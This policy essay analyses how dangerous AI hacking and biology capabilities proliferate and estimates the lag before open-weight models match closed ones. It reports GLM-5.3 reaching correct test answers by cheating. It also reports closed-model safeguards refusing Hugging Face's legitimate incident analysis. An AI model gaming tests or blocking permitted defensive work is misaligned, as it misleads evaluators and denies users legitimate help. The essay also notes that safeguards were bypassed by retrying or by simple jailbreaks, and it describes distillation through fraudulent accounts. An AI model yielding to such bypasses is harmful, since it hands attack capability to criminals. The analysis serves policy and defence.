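# Slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, and preparing quickly if it continues

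## How dangerous AI capabilities spread

AI proliferation is the spread of an AI capability from the few developers who first have it to many other people and organisations, including hostile ones. The word "proliferation" comes from nuclear policy, where it means the spread of weapons to more states. With AI, the worry is about dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could let one person or a small group cause mass harm. Most lists of these capabilities start with finding and exploiting software flaws and helping to make biological weapons.

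AI hacking ability has already spread. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, by its own account the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in) from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Within five months the Chinese company Z.ai had released a model, GLM-5.3, for anyone to download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it was also strong at building exploits on its own. They published through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an outside test by the security research firm Irregular is consistent with their judgment. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled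 tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, though still below those of the leading models.

States have had hackers and weapons laboratories for decades, but they can at least threaten each other with retaliation. A gang or a lone extremist is harder to deter, and what has mostly protected everyone else is that such people lack the skill. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan describes how AI could supply it. Hundreds or thousands of AI agents could search for security holes in parallel and write attack code as they go, or AI could give a non-expert step-by-step help with obtaining materials and producing a pathogen. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the dialogue between American and Chinese specialists for which Chan was writing, adds that skill alone rarely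 makes a catastrophe, and that AI design tools for biology are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily.

Nearly all the measurements of spread concern hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which made many of them, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. So the events of 2026 show how a dangerous capability can spread, but they provide little evidence about how far biological ability has spread.

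### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called model weights. Training sets their values, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

Most people use closed models, which they can reach only through the developer's service. The developer can monitor how the model is used, ban accounts, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In AISI's cyber tests, which go back to 2023, the frontier models (the most capable at a given date) have always been closed, and the best open-weight models have been some months behind.

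Developers of closed models guard against harmful use by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. Filters and bans work only while the developer controls access, so they stop working once the weights are published. Trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights, but someone who has the weights can often train the model to stop refusing. Sometimes even that is unnecessary. When AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

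Open weights are useful because of this same lack of control. A hospital or a bank can run such a model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it, and count on it not changing overnight. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. But the developer permanently gives up its later options, because copies end up on private systems that nobody can monitor. Not everyone can run these models, however. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) put the minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes and called the hardware hurdle brutal. An ordinary laptop can't meet that requirement, but a criminal group with some money could buy hardware that does.

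### Five routes

Dangerous capabilities spread most directly when a developer publishes a model's weights. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Vetted security partners tested the model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and on 28 August Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but worse than both at exploiting them. Z.ai had added filters and trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but in simulated attacks by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed these safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

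The developer and any government with authority over it can act on this route, as can the site that hosts the file to some extent, but they all have to act before the release. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would use or modify its model afterwards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Theft of weights can spread models that their developers never meant to share. A thief only needs to copy the weights, so the owner may not notice. Theft need not involve hacking. In January 2024 an unknown model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on the message board 4chan and beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the head of the French developer Mistral then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early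 access had posted an old Mistral model. The file carried a watermark, which may help to trace a leak but cannot reverse it. Stopping theft is mainly the developer's job, but the Mistral case shows that every customer and data centre that holds a copy is also responsible. A company will probably need its own government's help against foreign intelligence services.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a closed model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent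 accounts. Each question could look harmless, but volume and repetition revealed the campaigns, with tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Most safeguards aren't copied in this process. Whoever copies the model chooses which answers to train on, and those answers don't include the original developer's filters or account bans.

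The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later widened the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six companies, including Z.ai, and say that these companies went through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". In one statement, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A developer can see only the accounts on its own service, so detecting a campaign that moves between services also requires help from cloud companies and resellers, and governments to pass information between them.

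Developers can independently replicate a dangerous ability without access to anyone else's model, because they use similar methods on similar hardware, and both keep improving. The clearest example is from April 2026, when AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed in two rival models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, apparently developed separately. Smaller companies can also replicate abilities. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security firm Aisle said in June that its own agent system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. Few people can do much to prevent independent replication. Governments can restrict the supply of advanced chips, and laboratories can keep some methods secret, but at best these measures delay it.

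Attackers who misuse a hosted service get the model's help but not the model itself. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes attackers who manage teams of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in and check on them only occasionally. He notes that Anthropic has documented such workflows, including in its report on the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Anthropic could write that report because the attackers were using its service. The developer has by far the most power on this route because it can filter requests, investigate users and ban accounts, but it has trouble knowing who its customers are. One proxy network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

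The routes can also combine. The American agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens (word fragments) of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026, and in August Z.ai published GLM-5.3. This does not prove that GLM-5.3 got its hacking ability from GPT-5.5, but it shows how a capability leaked from a closed service could end up in a model that anyone can download. In that case, a policy that guards only one route would not stop the capability from spreading.

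### Why a costly ability becomes cheap

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the observation that each year the cost of training the best model in the world rises, while matching a level of capability that somebody has already reached gets steeply less expensive.

Dangerous AI capabilities spread in large part because training methods become more efficient, needing less computation for a given result. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an early measurement showing that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Better chips also make computation cheaper. These gains let smaller developers match the previous year's most advanced models, while developers with huge budgets use them to build more capable ones.

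Policy can therefore aim at two different targets. A frontier target concerns whatever is most advanced at the moment, such as how many actors can train the largest models. Such projects are fairly easy to find because they are few and need hundreds of thousands of leading chips. A fixed-capability target aims to keep a set level of ability out of reach, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, even as more people can afford it. Toner thinks export controls on chips can realistically limit who builds a world-class computing cluster but are useless for stopping someone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement" (GPUs are the chips that run AI models). Kembery sees the same problem in laws that apply only above a set amount of training computation, because as methods improve, a model below that threshold can still have the dangerous ability.

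Preventing misuse by terrorists or criminals is a fixed-capability target, and Toner uses a thought experiment to explain why the nuclear precedent fits it badly. In it, advances in weapons design keep reducing how much uranium a bomb needs and how far it must be enriched. At first, inspectors could watch large enrichment plants and stockpiles, as they do now. Later they would have to watch much smaller quantities, and eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner argues that AI follows this pattern, although real bomb-making never did.

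If anything, the comparison understates how easily AI capabilities can spread. In Toner's imagined world, every bomb-maker still has to make a bomb. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker doesn't have to train a model and needs only enough hardware to run it. As training costs fall, more organisations could develop the capability, and only one of them has to publish its weights for everyone else to have it.

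Delay is still useful. Toner favours modest efforts to slow the spread because they lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people know a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. She objects to treating permanent denial of access as the plan, though others dispute her objection.

### How rivals speed each other up

Developers watch one another, which makes capabilities spread faster than the cost curves alone would suggest. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, which was released on 16 June and preceded GLM-5.3, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The Chinese developer Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 at building exploits in CAISI's tests. Developers of closed models behave in much the same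 way. In June OpenAI made its specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and it overtook Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

Open models also attract users, sometimes because of the safeguards on closed models. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests, because analysing an attack looks a lot like carrying one out. The company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this kept the attacker's data and any passwords on its own machines. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, and said that small security teams and volunteer developers should have such tools too. That argument has some merit, which is part of why the pressure to publish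 is hard to resist.

When several developers have a dangerous capability, restraint by any one of them does less to stop it from spreading. Suppose, for illustration, that seven developers have it and each has an independent 20 percent chance of publishing within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79 percent. If one of the seven is persuaded never to publish, the chance is still about 74 percent. In reality the choices are not independent, because each release weakens the case for holding back the next one. *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of Chinese AI, counts at least seven developers in China alone that already release highly capable systems with open weights.

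Something similar happens with distillation. After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on it, Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Even so, Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview gave defenders several months with the stronger tool, and they found those 10,000 flaws while attackers had nothing comparable to download.

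Anyone who wants to use such a head start must first estimate how long it will last, because a measure that takes three years is no help against a capability that arrives in six months. The estimate then guides how to divide money and people between preventing the spread and preparing for it. Ways to slow the spread include vetting users, guarding model weights, setting rules on publication, limiting chips and making agreements between rivals, and they differ greatly in cost and in how they fail. The time gained must be used to repair software, watch for outbreaks, and build the resilience to absorb and recover from attacks by people who get the capability anyway.

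## Estimating how much time there is

How long a head start lasts depends mainly on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Anyone with published test results can estimate it in five steps:

1. Name the capability narrowly enough for a test to measure it.
2. Choose tests that the best models have not saturated, meaning that scores still have room to rise.
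3. Find the date when a closed model first reached the chosen score.
4. Find the date when a developer published the weights of a model that does as well.
5. From the days in between, subtract the time during which defenders could not use the closed model.

"Hacking" is too broad a capability for a single estimate of the lag. The research group Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index, and Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models. The evidence that the model was also ahead at finding flaws was much weaker. Companies recorded many more flaws after they got the model, but Anthropic had also given them up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. The security firm Aisle says that even some small open models can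 recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. So the lag for finding some kinds of flaw may be close to zero, while the lag for building exploits is several months.

Saturated tests can make the lag look shorter than it is, because two models near the highest achievable score get similar results even if one is much better. CyberGym, a popular benchmark, has this problem. A model receives descriptions of 1,507 old software flaws and must write code that uses each one to crash the program. Epoch AI found about 5 percent of the descriptions too vague, which puts the highest achievable score near 95 percent, and suspects the real ceiling is lower.

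### The lag in hacking ability

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which tested single skills such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works). A technically minded novice could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for more than ten years' experience. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

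AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model can stall when it lacks a hacking skill or when it loses track of a long plan.

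Together, these results put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the next candidate, and the British and American institutes tested it jointly on ExploitBench before Moonshot published the weights. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a model earns credit for each stage from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. According to The Decoder, one possible reason is that Anthropic's filters keep answers about such exploits out of the data that a distiller can collect.

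On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If one success in ten counts as a match, Kimi K3 was less than four months behind Mythos Preview. But it had not yet matched the leading American models if the standard is how far a typical run gets.

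Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, the frontier closed model in June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but did not succeed. Neither model broke into the most difficult network, Zero Energy.

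Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so the lag here was 148 days, or just under five months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. But with only ten runs, the test can't rule out a sizeable difference between the two models. A model that succeeds half the time would score three or fewer out of ten in about one in six such tests.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August. The gap between them is about 143 days, or 4.7 months.

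The trusted defenders in Anthropic's programme had the model from the first day, so they have no delay to subtract. A software company that got access 60 days later would have had 83 days. Governments can also shorten defenders' head start. In June, as Martin notes, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Foreign defenders lose part of their head start for as long as such an order lasts.

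The 143-day figure is right only if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, and the sources disagree about that. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI had measured 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2. The comparison is rough because test set-ups differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in one official test and 24 percent in another. Still, GLM-5.3's gap of about three points to Mythos Preview is small compared with its gain of more than thirty over GLM-5.2. Z.ai also reported 84.5 percent on CyberGym, just above Mythos 5's 83.8 percent, but that test is saturated, so the result is weak evidence.

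Others have since confirmed that the jump was large. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The September judgment of Fasano and colleagues also supports this. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working Firefox exploits from published fixes for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch's page *Open-weight models*.

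Other evidence, however, suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up. It still trailed the leading models in Irregular's multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Irregular's finding that the model got some of its correct answers by cheating, so a raw score can overstate what it can do. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 stood where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from late August gives late January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

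Some of the confusion arises because Mythos Preview existed in two versions. In AISI's first published test, it completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training), which completed the same network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A model that matched the early version could therefore still be well behind the later one.

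But the main disagreement is about which capability to count. There is a fairly good case that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building an exploit from a known flaw, which would make the lag about 143 days. It had probably not caught up at carrying out a long attack alone, so the lag for that capability is probably longer. K3.1 Pro is the model most likely to have caught up first. It performed comparably to Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview, and its weights came out 211 days after 7 April, a lag of nearly seven months. However, AISI used new networks for this comparison, not the ones on which it had tested Mythos Preview.

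Defenders should plan with the shorter figure, because a model that only builds exploits is already useful to a skilled criminal, who can do the other parts of an attack himself.

Even 211 days is quick compared with the earlier trend. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend in hacking ability, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. The leading developer's leap therefore gave defenders less time than its size suggested, because open-weight developers also moved ahead of the trend.

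The same method gives a forecast for the next level. In early December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy. Adding 4 to 7 months suggests that an open-weight model would be able to do the same between April and July 2027, or a little sooner counting from the OpenAI models' release. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027.

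### When attackers can afford it

A model that anyone can download may still cost too much to use widely. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but it didn't get nearly as far. On narrow tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The two models were released only five months apart.

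Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year. A task that costs C today will then cost C/13ᵗ after t years. The time until that equals a budget B is

t = ln(C/B) / ln 13.

For example, each successful attack by K3.1 Pro on AISI's simulated company network cost about $42 to run. Suppose a criminal group wants to break into 2,000 similar networks and has $10,000, or $5 per break-in. At today's price it would need $84,000. The formula gives ln(42/5) / ln 13 ≈ 0.83 years, so the group could afford the campaign after about ten months.

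The $42 may be too low, since only three runs in ten succeeded. If the failed runs cost as much as the successful ones, each success costs about $140, and the wait rises to nearly 16 months. More than tripling the starting cost adds less than half a year, so errors in C change the estimate fairly little. If prices do fall this fast, high prices alone won't protect people for long.

The calculation assumes that prices fall steadily, by a factor of 13 each year, and that this rate holds for hacking. The result depends heavily on the rate. If the price fell only fourfold a year, a group starting at $42 per success would have to wait about a year and a half instead of ten months. The formula also covers only the cost of running the model. A criminal still has to find a way into each network, avoid the police and turn the break-in into money, and those costs may not fall at all.

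### How the estimate goes wrong

The true lag is probably somewhat shorter than the measured one, because testers may not get the best out of an open-weight model. Instructions, tools and extra training all affect what a model can do. AISI made no special effort to optimise them, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate the open-weight models. When CAISI left out a prompt instruction that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. An attacker with the weights has months to find such improvements. The closed models, by contrast, took these tests with their outer filters switched off, which shows their full ability.

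The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. In The Last Ones, nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers included a route to the goal. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how AISI made its newer company network harder, with antivirus software on every machine, weaker login methods disabled and signed network traffic. It still had no human defenders. These simplifications affect estimates of the lag less than predictions of harm, because both models face the same easy network. A model that passes the test may still fail against a well-defended company.

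Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the scores he compares sooner than the public dates suggest, with unreleased models. The technical lag would then be longer, but defenders wouldn't gain any time, because they can't use a model that nobody has offered them. Open-weight developers also have their models before they publish the weights. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August, day 129, and anyone who got hold of it then didn't have to wait until day 143.

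Open-weight models can improve in sudden jumps, and the most serious error is to assume that they improve smoothly. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so Z.ai did not have to repeat the long first stage of training. Axios reported that Z.ai let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled in the two months between the releases. In late July, the best evidence was that Kimi K3 could not complete any of the 41 exploits. A forecaster might have concluded from this that open-weight models were far behind Mythos Preview, but Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 about three weeks later. AISI had warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's jumps.

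A lag measured in one field may also be wrong for another, as these results show:

| Open-weight model | Ability | Level matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | Earlier closed frontier | 6–7 months | Barry |
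| K3.1 Pro | Simulated company networks | Mythos 5 | About 5 months | AISI |
| K3.1 Pro | General ability | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |

For K3.1 Pro, the lag in hacking is more than twice the lag in general ability. Part of the difference comes from the method, since Raschka counts only publicly available closed models. But Epoch AI also finds a shorter lag in general ability than in hacking, with the general lag averaging four months since January 2026. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. So adding or subtracting a fixed number of months is not a safe way to convert a general lag into a hacking lag.

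It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking either. AISI's range fell between 2025 and July 2026 and has held steady since. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four months in 2026.

### Biology

The 2026 tests provide no comparable figure for biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The result therefore measures the model's willingness to help, but not how useful that help would be.

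General science tests don't fill the gap. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 92.9 for Mythos Preview. Scores this high leave little room to tell the models apart. The difference was larger on FrontierScience, which uses olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 and Mythos Preview 83.0. But someone trying to grow a pathogen mostly needs help with practical problems, such as a procedure that keeps failing, and neither test covers that.

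A proper estimate would need a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with a closed model's help, and later the same trial with an open-weight model. Without these trials, planners can only use the lag between closed and open-weight models in general ability, which was roughly two to six months for several major open-weight releases. They have no evidence that the lag is similar in biology.

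## Deciding how much to prevent and how much to prepare

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. Governments and companies can put money and political effort into lengthening that gap or into preparing for when it closes. Almost everyone who writes about this choice wants some of both, so they mostly disagree about how much of each.

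### Four positions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for prevention. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rival states agreed to keep the ingredients of those weapons from terrorists because no state gained from terrorists having them. The paper's nonproliferation policy has three pillars. Compute security means knowing where every advanced AI chip is and stopping smugglers. Information security means guarding model weights and research secrets. AI security means safeguards, plus identity checks on customers and government testing. The paper also proposes that states agree to let nobody publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. It has a separate plan for the rivalry between superpowers, which is deterrence by sabotage.

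Toner agrees that AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she would use the adaptation buffer to build defences rather than try to deny access forever. She thinks society could lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when everyone has the capability, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that people can start preparing sooner. OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had begun.

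Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, so Toner is mistaken to read them as arguing for permanent denial. The two sides disagree less about the purpose of delay than about how much delay is achievable and what the tradeoffs would be.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, would put resilience first. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to "extraordinary" government interventions, meaning those that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden the makers of a tool instead of the criminals who misuse it, or bypass the normal political process, for instance by executive order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they require. They accept voluntary testing before release and call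 chip export controls a modest step. But they would rather fund AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by which of five stages of harm they affect: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use succeeds, and damage follows. Restrictions affect the first two stages, and adaptation affects the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, and make success less likely by training employees and letting only a few of them open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage by planting misleading documents on its servers, so that a thief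 can't trust what he steals.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction, comparing it with climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also build flood defences. They cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, speed limits and drink-driving laws accounted for much of the decline.

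Supporters of open models see wide access as a defence in itself. Their open letter of July 2026, published on Nvidia's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that many independent teams will find more weaknesses than a few companies can. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies signed the letter, including OpenAI.

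Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is one of the best-known supporters of open models. In his April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argued that the world can't rely on a single private company to secure its essential software, and that a country that bans open models only lets another country take the lead. But he also estimated that open models would take 6 to 18 months to catch up, and called that delay "a total blessing". He allowed that hacking might turn out to be a red line for open release. So even his position depends on some delay, though he expects to get it without a ban.

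### How long delay can last, and what enforcing it takes

The measured lag of open models doesn't show how much delay nonproliferation could add. Kapoor and Narayanan reason that if open models are a few months behind, nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. If that were right, the case for strict enforcement would be very weak. But the lag they cite arose while developers in several countries were free to publish whatever they liked. A policy's benefit is how much it lengthens the lag, and that increase could be close to zero or longer than the present lag.

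The difference is unlikely to be very large, because the cost of matching an existing ability falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computation to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3, so an inspector trying to contain its abilities would have had dozens of organisations to watch instead of one.

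Hendrycks and colleagues rely on controlling chips, which governments can count because they are physical objects. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's buyer, inspectors would visit data centres, and the chips could report their location and shut down if someone moved them abroad. Their regime is otherwise milder than its critics fear. They would rather make developers liable for catastrophic misuse than license them. They also don't try to protect secrets from the most capable states, partly because doing so would require American AI companies to expel many of their foreign researchers.

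Under that restraint, a company in a rival power that can build a dangerous model can also publish it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The plan then depends on the proposed agreement about what nobody may publish, which Hendrycks and colleagues spell out only for virology.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to respond to such holes by adding more and more controls, such as licences for each release, limits on open weights and perhaps limits on paid access to capable models. They ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They cite encryption as a precedent. The American government restricted its export, proposed mandatory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking now depends on the technology. The parallel is imperfect, because encryption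 mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that builds exploits is about as useful to attackers as to defenders.

Resilience is also hard to enforce, because legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, and that officials are tempted to restrict a handful of companies instead because that is much simpler. But they also point out that a policy of restriction alone would be fragile. One cheaper training method could defeat it, and the capability would reach a society that had done nothing else to prepare.

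### Who gains more from wide access

The strongest arguments that defenders will have the advantage are that they far outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe (2026) makes these arguments in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He thinks AI adds less to what skilled attackers can do, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation. He also notes that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for a few years without transforming crime.

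Older security tools provide some support. Fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became mainly defensive tools, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. But earlier transitions did harm, the same essay acknowledges. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites.

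Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputes the general claim. In a company statement, he says he doesn't want a ban on open models, but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, tested before release to find out which it favors. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that the balance will vary from tool to tool. That seems right, and it means neither side can settle the matter with a general principle.

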